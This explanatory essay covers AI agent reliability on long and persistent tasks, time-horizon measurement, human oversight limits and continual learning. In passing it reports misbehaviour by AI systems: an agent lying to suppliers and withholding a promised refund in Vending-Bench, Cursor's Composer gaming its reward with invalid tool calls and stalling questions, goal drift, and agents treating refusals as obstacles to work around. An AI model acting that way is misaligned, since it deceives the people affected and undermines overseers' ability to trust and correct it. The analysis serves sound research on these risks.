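Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The task then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

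Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning in 2023 to argue against language models in general. He supposed that each token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

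The formula follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions fit agents badly. Many different sequences of tokens produce the same working program, so an odd choice of token rarely prevents success. Errors are also not independent, because a model that misunderstands the request may make twenty related mistakes that it might otherwise have avoided.

An agent can also correct its own errors. If the login agent introduces a typing error, the next test run fails and the agent can fix the line. Suppose it makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten. It then leaves an uncorrected error on 0.1% of steps, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

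Someone who agrees with LeCun can reply that this only changes the meaning of *e*, and that a long enough run will still fail if a small chance of an unrecoverable error remains at each step. That is true, but it doesn't establish how long that run must be. To complete half of its runs of 100,000 tokens, a model can make at most about one unrecoverable error per 144,000 tokens. Current agents complete many tasks of that size. The weak part of LeCun's argument is the claim that the problem can't be fixed, since developers have greatly reduced the rate of unrecoverable errors without the redesign he thought necessary.

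### Ord's constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next moment, given that it hasn't failed so far. In the simplest model this rate is constant, as it is for the decay of a radioactive atom. If an agent completes half of all tasks of length *h*, its success rate on tasks of length *t* is

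*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

so *h* works like a half-life. Ord measures *t* by how long the task takes a person, not by how long the agent runs. Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour should therefore have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. Its 99% horizon should be less than one minute.

Testing this prediction requires measurements of both horizons, and METR publishes them.

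### How METR measures time horizons

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. It then runs an agent six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent earned the score without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

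*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to human working time, unlike the turn lengths in Claude Code. It doesn't mean that the agent matches an experienced employee, because METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, and someone who knows the project would often finish sooner. Solving a thousand one-hour problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because the later problems don't depend on the earlier ones.

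METR's figures for two Claude models don't fit the constant-hazard prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports both values for Opus 4.5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant | 80% horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

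For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is at most 0.19 of the 50% horizon, well below 0.32. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, but even that gives a ratio of only 0.25. Kwa and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as their 50% horizons.

So these agents fail more often on short tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts, given how well they do on long ones. Ord came to the same view in February 2026, after a new analysis of METR's data added a second parameter, *k*, which lets the hazard change during a task. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is lower. The estimates for agents clustered around 0.6. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on his website, Ord said the analysis had convinced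 him that his earlier model was probably wrong.

### Do agents become safer from failure as they go on?

A falling hazard would help long runs, because an agent that had survived the first few hours would be less likely to fail in the next few. The hazard could fall because the agent recovers from errors, or because the task's hardest decisions, such as choosing the overall design of a program, come early.

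But the same curve can arise when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour for half of all tasks and ten hours for the other half. The agent then completes about 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks, with nearly all of the ten-hour successes coming from the easier half. If every task had the same constant hazard, a 72% success rate at one hour would imply only about 4% at ten hours. The agent's hazard therefore appears to fall over time, even though it is constant within each task.

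METR's data suggest that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how reliably a model completes them. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes by the estimate METR uses for this comparison. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many tasks, then, the outcome depends more on the task than on chance.

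Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if *β* is 1 or less, METR's curve is always compatible both with constant hazards that vary between tasks and with hazards that rise within each task. Time-horizon curves like those for the two Claude models therefore can't show that agents become more reliable as they work through a task.

Zhao gets around this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task, because the agent faces two hours of risk either way. If the hazard falls during a task, the single task that succeeds as often as both runs should be longer than two hours, and if the hazard rises, it should be shorter.

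Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence suggested that the hazard was not falling and was possibly rising. In the newer data, the result was the same for three of the five strong models that allowed the best comparison, but the pattern disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

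A rising hazard would partly support the worry about compounding errors, though in a different form from LeCun's, with early mistakes making later ones more likely. But the data would look the same if longer tasks were disproportionately harder for agents than for people, and Zhao notes that only tests of one task at several lengths could separate these explanations. The analysis also assumes that repeated runs are independent, which nobody can verify from the data. The analysis still undermines the conclusion that an agent has proved reliable once it has run for a while.

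The disagreement matters most for high reliability, which a person needs before leaving an agent alone. If Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours, a constant hazard would give it a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. With *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon would be about 50 seconds. Ord points out that his preferred curve fits the data about as well as METR's, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twenty. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

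### The latest time horizons, and why the longest are unreliable

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks METR had, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee reports that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

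The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

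Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. An agent can check a program by running it, but it has no comparable way to tell whether a research idea is good.

Some critics think that even METR's ordinary tasks are too clean to represent real work. Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that software scores the tasks automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes are rarely penalized. This last difference from real work matters a lot for a persistent loop, because an agent can retry a failed repair on a test program without doing harm, but it cannot take back an email sent to the wrong customer.

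Companies' own data give a better idea of how agents perform on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish its researchers' tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work: agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 35% of those that involved launching it.

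Naam estimates from such data that the 80% horizon for real research work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured by how long people take, and METR's testers would take longer over a task than the company's own specialists. But the gap is still far too large to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that can be handed to a model.

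Both sets of figures can be right. Agents have improved very quickly at long tasks with a clear test of success, and OpenAI's figures for messier work have also roughly doubled in seven months, though from a much lower level.

### Experiments with very long runs

Time-horizon tasks are difficult as well as long, so a failure may have little to do with length. The startup Andon Labs tried to isolate the effect of length with *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gives agents an easy job that lasts for months of simulated time. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. A run can take more than 20 million tokens, far more than any context window, so the agent has to rely on notes and searches of its records.

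The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, while a person finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model failed in some runs, often after misreading a delivery date or forgetting an order. In some of these runs, the agent turned to something unrelated and rarely returned to the business. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the context window filled up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

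Later models are better at staying on task. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same type, describes Vending-Bench 2, which lengthens the job to a simulated year, and an Arena version in which several agents compete with one machine each. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished the year with about $8,000 on average, again starting from $500. The company also reported that the agent had lied to suppliers and withheld a refund it had promised a customer. An agent that stays on task for a year can therefore still behave badly, and can do so for longer than one that loses track of its task.

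An agent may also keep working competently but towards a goal other than the one it was assigned. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested for this by giving agents a goal in their instructions and then exposing them to competing objectives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens, though every model drifted to some degree. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to copy the pattern of earlier actions as the transcript lengthened.

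Sonnet's low score is limited evidence that it resists drift, because Arike and colleagues concluded that their environment was too simple to measure drift reliably in models of that strength. The agents they tested were also simple, with goals that came only from a prompt. For studying current agents that run for days, the experiment is mainly useful as a design that researchers could repeat with longer runs.

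In programming, the damage can build up in the agent's code. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 coding agents 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint the requirements grow, and the agent has to extend its own earlier code. No agent solved any problem from start to finish, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues also found that the code grew more repetitive with each extension and that its complexity became concentrated in a few places. In the login example, an agent might handle every new type of account by adding another condition to one function in auth.ts. The tests would pass each time, but the function would get harder to change safely. Instructions to write cleaner code reduced these problems at the start by up to a third but didn't slow how quickly the code got worse. A user who checked only whether the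 latest tests passed could miss the decline until a later change failed.

### Agents that wake on a schedule or an event

These runs all end, but some agents stay available indefinitely. The best-known is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant by the programmer Peter Steinberger, which became popular in early 2026. It runs in the background on the user's computer, and the user talks to it through ordinary messaging apps. It can wake when a message arrives, at a time the user has set, or at regular intervals, by default every half hour. At each regular wake-up, it reads a short checklist and decides whether anything needs doing.

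An always-on agent doesn't need a model that thinks continuously. Its harness puts a second loop around the ordinary one:

```
repeat while the agent is switched on:
    wait for a timer, a message or another event
    history = read(instructions, saved notes, the new event)
    run the ordinary agent loop until it ends or reaches a limit
    save notes for next time
```

In a persistent loop, a reply without a tool call sends the agent back to waiting instead of returning control to the user. The agent can therefore start work again when nobody is watching or has asked for anything. Only its saved notes carry information from one wake-up to the next.

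Even rare errors matter when a model runs in a persistent loop. An agent that wakes every half hour runs 48 times a day. If one run in a thousand does something harmful, the chance of at least one harmful run is about 5% in a day, 29% in a week and 76% in a month.

ShellBench suggests that current error rates on everyday work are much higher than one in a thousand. Its tasks involve emails, calendars, receipts and chats, including some outdated information and phishing messages. The agents failed more than a third of attempts and broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. In one task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

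The researchers built traps into these tasks, so an ordinary week would probably produce fewer violations. They also didn't test consumer products such as Muse, Dots and Claude Duet in their own harnesses, which may have extra protections. Still, an agent that usually succeeds but sometimes fails is poorly suited to repeating a job every day without review.

### Budgets, timeouts and checkpoints

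The simplest way to contain a persistent loop is to limit how much it can do before it stops. A developer can cap turns and spending, and set a timeout that ends any command or run that takes too long. A cap of 50 cents per run still lets an agent that wakes every half hour spend $24 a day, so an always-on agent also needs a daily or monthly cap.

A tight token budget can also make a capable agent look incapable. In METR's tests, a run that stops at the limit counts as a failure even if the agent was close to finishing, so METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens, but people using agents in everyday work may not.

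Raising the budget doesn't always help, however. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR's interviews with contributors suggested people needed about $2,500 of work for each further 1% gain. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. At least on this task, the agents ran out of useful ideas before they had spent the budget. METR estimated that agents were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

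A checkpoint is a saved state to which the harness or the user can return. Checkpoints can make long runs much more reliable if a test detects errors. For example, the 100-step task with 99% success per step can be divided into ten blocks of ten steps, each of which succeeds about 90% of the time. If a test catches every failed block and the agent may repeat it once from the checkpoint, the success rate per block rises to about 99%, and the success rate for the whole task rises from 37% to 91%.

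That calculation assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks every time, and another attempt at those would have achieved nothing. Restoring files also doesn't cancel a payment or delete a message from someone else's inbox, so the checkpoint for such actions has to be a pause beforehand for a person or another program to approve them.

### What a loop does to safety

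A persistent loop makes it harder for people to review everything an agent does. If an agent takes 100 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, the review takes 50 minutes of every hour, so one person cannot keep up with two agents. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges customers, and that the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. A person can read only a small part of what agents produce at that rate.

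People can respond by reviewing only the actions that matter most. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible, which suggests that this could be manageable if the harness can reliably identify those actions. But a reviewer who sees one action in a hundred may miss a problem that builds up gradually, such as the worsening code in SlopCodeBench or an agent drifting from its goal, because each step can look fine on its own.

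On the other hand, a loop lets a model discover its mistakes, which it can't do if it answers only once. The login agent can run the tests, see that its edit broke something and undo it before the programmer sees it. It can also stop to ask for help. Because every action passes through the harness, people have more opportunities to intervene than with a fixed script that runs to the end, but only if someone has set up the checks and pays attention to them.

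An agent's own checks help more when its mistakes produce a signal, such as a failing test or an error message. But about 10% of ShellBench attempts that produced the right result also violated a safety requirement, and an agent that checks only the result will count those as successes. Similarly, an agent that has misunderstood its goal will check its work against the wrong goal. These errors need an outside check, for instance by a reviewer who has the original request but not the agent's long transcript.

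Developers have trained agents to try another approach when an action fails, instead of repeating it as AutoGPT did. But a refused command looks much like a failed one to the agent, since both come back as the result of a tool call. A persistent agent may therefore try to work around a restriction as it would a bug, so developers also have to train it to treat a refusal as an instruction to stop.

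## Why do deployed models learn so little from use?

An agent that starts every half hour runs about 17,500 times a year. A person who did a job that often would get much better at it, but the agent's weights don't change between releases, so anything it learns has to go into its saved notes.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of continual learning by what changes with experience. At the first level, only the context within a session changes. At the second, the system also writes to an external store that later sessions can read. At the third, the model's parameters change.

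They describe a system after turn *t* of session *s* by an internal state *z*, which can include the transcript, stored notes and weights. The system's response to an input *x* is then a random draw from the distribution

*p*( · | *z*(*s*, *t*), *x*)

Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system frozen if *z* never changes, so the same request always has the same distribution of responses. By that standard, an agent with a notes file isn't frozen, even though its weights don't change. The researchers don't count the release of a new model version, or a single round of extra training that a user starts, because neither is a continuous response to experience.

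### One correction at three levels

Suppose the login agent changes auth.ts so that it ignores capital letters in usernames. The programmer objects that usernames in this project are case-sensitive.

At the first level, the objection stays in the transcript, so the agent reverses its edit and will probably treat usernames correctly for the rest of the session. The correction may disappear when the harness summarises a long transcript, and it will disappear when the session ends.

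At the second level, the agent also writes a line about usernames in its notes, and the harness loads the notes next month. The agent may fail to identify the correction as worth saving, or it may save it in a file that covers all the programmer's projects and then make the opposite mistake in the next project. But the programmer can open the file, see what the agent recorded and delete it.

At the third level, a training program adjusts the weights so that the model is less likely to produce the rejected edit. The agent no longer needs the note, so the lesson takes up no room in the context window. But if all users share the weights, a rule from one project affects everyone's projects. People also can't find the rule about usernames by reading the weights.

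### How current products remember

Almost all the lasting memory in current agents is at the second level. The simplest kind is an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md, which a person usually writes. Sending the file with every request is reliable but gives the model much more to process. Over 50 passes, a 2,000-token file adds 100,000 tokens, although providers can reuse much of the computation.

Skills partly avoid this problem. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts that the agent can run. The harness first shows the model only a name and a short description, and the model reads the rest if the task requires it. Pacchiardi and colleagues count skills as second-level learning. An agent that has worked out how to set up a project's test database can save the procedure as a skill and start from a working script next time.

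When a store is too large to load, the harness can use retrieval. It splits the stored documents into passages, and a separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The model also embeds the current request, and the harness adds the passages with the most similar embeddings to the context. This works well when the request resembles the note. But if the programmer asks for a new sign-up form, the search may not find the note about capital letters, and the agent will then repeat its mistake.

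Some products also review past sessions and save what seems useful. PaperAgent's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding 'Dreaming' to Their LLMs* reports that Anthropic's version lets Claude Managed Agents go over their history after a session, and that it raised task completion sixfold at Harvey, a legal technology company. OpenAI's version, released for ChatGPT in June 2026, reportedly raised its recall of stored facts from 41.5% to 82.8%, which would still leave about one attempt in six failing. These are second-hand figures for the companies' own products, and a sixfold gain at one customer depends heavily on how badly the agents did before.

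Stored text is also better at conveying facts than skill. A programmer who has repaired a thousand login faults has a sense of where to look that they could not fully write down. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) tested something similar. They gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not seen in training, and asked for translations into English. A model that relied only on its context could manage one language at a time, but when it had to learn both in sequence, its performance fell largely back to where it had been before it saw any material. The result suggests that reading about a skill is a poor substitute for acquiring it, though stronger models would probably do better.

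### Why new training can damage old abilities

The best-known technical reason to keep weights frozen is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new tasks makes a model worse at old ones (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*).

Training reduces a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some set of data. A small training step on new data moves the weights against the gradient of the new loss, ∇*L*_new, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the step has size *η*, the loss on old tasks changes by approximately

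Δ*L*_old ≈ −*η* (∇*L*_old · ∇*L*_new)

Training on new data also improves performance on old tasks when the gradients for the two point in similar directions, so that their dot product is positive, but worsens it when they point in opposing directions. Nothing in the new data corrects this loss.

A model with only two weights can show the effect. It takes two inputs and outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Both weights start at 1, so it correctly answers 2 to the input (1, 1). Training it to answer 3 to the input (1, 0) raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because only *w*₁ affects that answer. The model now gets the new example right but answers 4 to the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have got both right, and training on the two examples together would have found them.

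The two-weight model had room for both answers, but it forgot one because the new training didn't include the old example. Behrouz and colleagues instead attribute forgetting to limited capacity, since a model with too few parameters has to overwrite some of them to store anything new. Capacity must also matter when a model is nearly full.

The obvious remedy for forgetting is to mix old data with the new, or to retrain on everything. Behrouz and colleagues consider full retraining effective but too expensive to do often. Mixing costs less, but someone must have suitable old data and choose the right amount. An agent that learned alone on a programmer's laptop would see only that programmer's projects, which is close to the worst case for forgetting.

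### A product that updates weights from live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has been training models on live use since at least September 2025. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trained Tab on which suggestions people accepted, released the updated model, and collected reactions to that model for the next update. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, while most other providers, according to Jain, released a new model every few months.

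The training rewards the model according to what the user does. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. With a more complicated reward of this type, Cursor produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

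In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor was doing the same with Composer, the model behind its coding agent, and could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a comparison of versions among live users, the updated agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

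Those gains are modest, and Composer gets most of its ability from other training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the published weights of another model, Kimi 2.5, trained it further on a large dataset of code, and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated harness.

Forgetting seems manageable here, probably because millions of programmers supply a broad mix of tasks. If the same kinds of request recur from week to week, training corrects any loss of ability on them. A model trained on a single user's requests would have much less of this protection.

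User feedback is a bigger difficulty. A programmer may reject a good suggestion because they have changed their mind, or accept a faulty one and find the fault a week later. Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say that progress requires large batches. The reward can also favour the wrong behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers found both problems and changed the training, but a model that learned by itself on a user's computer would have no engineers to catch such problems.

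This method also needs a huge amount of data. Tab receives 400 million requests a day, or between 25 and 33 million during one cycle. If a Composer cycle uses a billion tokens, a correction of 1,000 tokens makes up one millionth of it. The programmer's remark about usernames would have no noticeable effect, which is better for most other projects. Cursor's models therefore learn what programmers in general tend to accept, and a programmer who wants their own preferences remembered still needs a notes file. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

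It is debatable whether this is third-level learning, because the weights of each version stay fixed while people use it and the company tests each new version before release. Cursor's updates resemble ordinary model releases in this way but are far more frequent. They show that a developer with enough traffic and a fairly clear measure of success can update a deployed model several times a day.

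### Reasons that better training would not remove

Developers would have reasons to freeze weights even if training on live use worked perfectly. One is that they can test a single version, give it to everyone, and reproduce a customer's reported fault on the same model. If a million agents each learned from their own user, they would become a million different models, and Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test such systems after every change. The results of a safety evaluation made at release would gradually stop applying to the models in use.

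Separate weights for each user are also expensive to store and run. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a million personal copies would need about 54 million gigabytes. Sharing one copy lets a provider process many users' requests together, which uses its chips much more efficiently.

Engineers can reduce the cost by leaving the main weights unchanged and training a small addition for each user. A common method, low-rank adaptation, represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 25 million entries, while two thin matrices of width 16 have 160,000 in total, or 0.64% as many. This makes cost a weaker reason for freezing weights, though somebody still has to pay for the training.

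Privacy is a harder problem. Models can reproduce parts of their training text, and in 2020 Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. If a shared model trained on everyone's sessions, one company's code might appear in another company's answers. A user can delete something they told an agent from a notes file, but removing a single fact from a model's weights without damaging the rest is still an open research problem, as Search Engine Journal notes in an article on Google's research. Separate weights for each user would prevent leaks between customers but wouldn't make deletion easier.

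Shared learning also lets some users influence the responses everyone else gets. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, telling people it would get smarter as they chatted with it. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

It is unclear how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users, though people often say it learned hatred from them. Many of its worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, which involves no learning. Other posts were not direct repetitions, so Tay may have learned something from its conversations. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked, but it has not published a full technical account of how Tay learned. The case is good evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but it reveals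 little about weight updates in particular, because a shared store of notes would be exposed to the same people.

Pooling data from many users gives some protection. A thousand accounts that each sent Tab a thousand requests a day would produce only 0.25% of its traffic. But the same accounts could supply most of the data on a rarely used programming library, and pre-release tests would catch the damage only if they covered that library.

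### Research on models that keep learning

Google researchers have tried to reduce forgetting by changing the model's design. In the transformer, which nearly all language models use, some layers respond to each new token while others, which hold much of the model's knowledge, never change after training. Nested Learning treats these as two extremes in a range of update rates. Its test model, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates, so that new information can pass gradually from fast blocks to slow ones. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), from the same line of work, describes a model that updates its core memory while it runs.

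The sleep framework adds a way of moving information between the blocks. Behrouz and colleagues published it in June 2026, and Google Research (2026) presented it on its blog on 27 October. While awake, the model stores new material in its faster blocks. During sleep it receives no input. The training program adds a small set of new parameters to a slower block and trains them to preserve what the model could do before its fast block changed. Other parameters stay fixed during this step, so the new knowledge doesn't overwrite the old. The program then clears temporary parameters from the fast block to make room for new material.

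In a second stage, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes practice texts for itself. The program selects the most promising, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for texts that improved a copy's score. This builds on SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues' 2025 method in which a model writes its own training material and learns which kinds help.

Behrouz and colleagues tested whether these methods can put new facts into a model's weights. The model trained on encyclopedia passages and then had to answer questions about them without seeing the text.

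| Method | Correct answers after one passage | Correct answers after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep with dreaming | 48.9% | 46.2% |

The model learned almost nothing from ordinary fine-tuning, which illustrates how inefficiently models learn from small amounts of data. It learned far more from practice texts. SEAL had already achieved most of this improvement, and the full sleep method added only two or three points. Even at its best, the model failed to answer more than half of the questions correctly.

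The sleep method did better at preventing forgetting. In the translation experiment, a version of Hope with three consolidation stages learned both languages in sequence and scored nearly as well as when it learned each alone, while ordinary fine-tuning badly hurt performance in at least one language.

These results weaken the technical case for frozen weights but do not overturn it. The experiments used small models, mostly with one to eight billion parameters. Search Engine Journal notes that Google did not say how much computing a sleep cycle takes and announced no plans to use the method in a product, and that nobody outside the team had replicated the results. The new facts also came from tidy documents, whereas a user's corrections may be vague, contradictory or wrong. SEAL also takes a lot of computing, because it has to train on each candidate text to find out whether it helps. Behrouz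 and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of self-improvement can cause forgetting.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its own weights without any gradient training. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, a copy of its weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a Python workspace. The model wrote code to alter particular weights, compared the edited version with the original, and chose whether to submit the edit. It could run up to 20 tests per session.

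In the main series of eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems the model hadn't seen. Another gained 4.0 points, and the third gained 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

The best edit changed one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated a sentence 549 times without giving an answer. The edit seems mainly to have made the model better at stopping, which is useful but different from learning a new fact or skill. It also depended on thousands of practice problems with known answers, which everyday use rarely provides.

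Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, but the gains don't accumulate, because each session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The evidence also comes from a single model family. The two-billion-parameter version made no edit, while the four- and nine-billion-parameter versions broke themselves, and the nine-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The Rio Times, whose article came from its automated newsroom, had found no independent replication by 26 November. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every self-edited model before it is used.

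### How far are frozen weights a choice?

The answer depends on whose experience the model should learn from. Developers can already update a shared model using reactions from many users, as Cursor does. Other companies with popular coding agents probably leave months between releases largely by choice. Companies have less choice when feedback is slow or unclear. Cursor usually learns within an hour whether a programmer liked an edit, but a company whose agent gives tax advice may not find out about a mistake until the following year, if at all.

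Learning from one person's corrections is different because the main obstacle seems to be a lack of ability. Giving the login agent permission to change its weights today would probably not make it more useful. With ordinary fine-tuning, the correction about usernames would probably either have too little effect or make the agent apply it in cases where it was wrong. The methods that might do better have worked only in small experiments.

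If researchers solve that problem, many developers may still keep the weights frozen, because notes are easier to check, delete and keep separate than changes to the weights. To measure what this choice gives up, a developer could give two groups of users the same agent, one with a notes file and the other with a small set of trainable weights for each user, and let both groups correct it for several months. The developer would then compare how often each version repeated a corrected mistake and how well each still did on unrelated work. If the version with notes did as well, users would lose very little from frozen weights.

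## What happens to safety when an agent learns after release?

Before releasing a model, a developer tests how it responds to dangerous requests, and a government institute may test it too. The results are informative only if people then use the model the testers examined. If the model's weights are frozen, they do, at least until the next version comes out.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain how learning after release undermines safety evaluations. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot then adjusts its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so six months later people are using a model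 that no evaluator has tested.

### How CodeBot's test results expire

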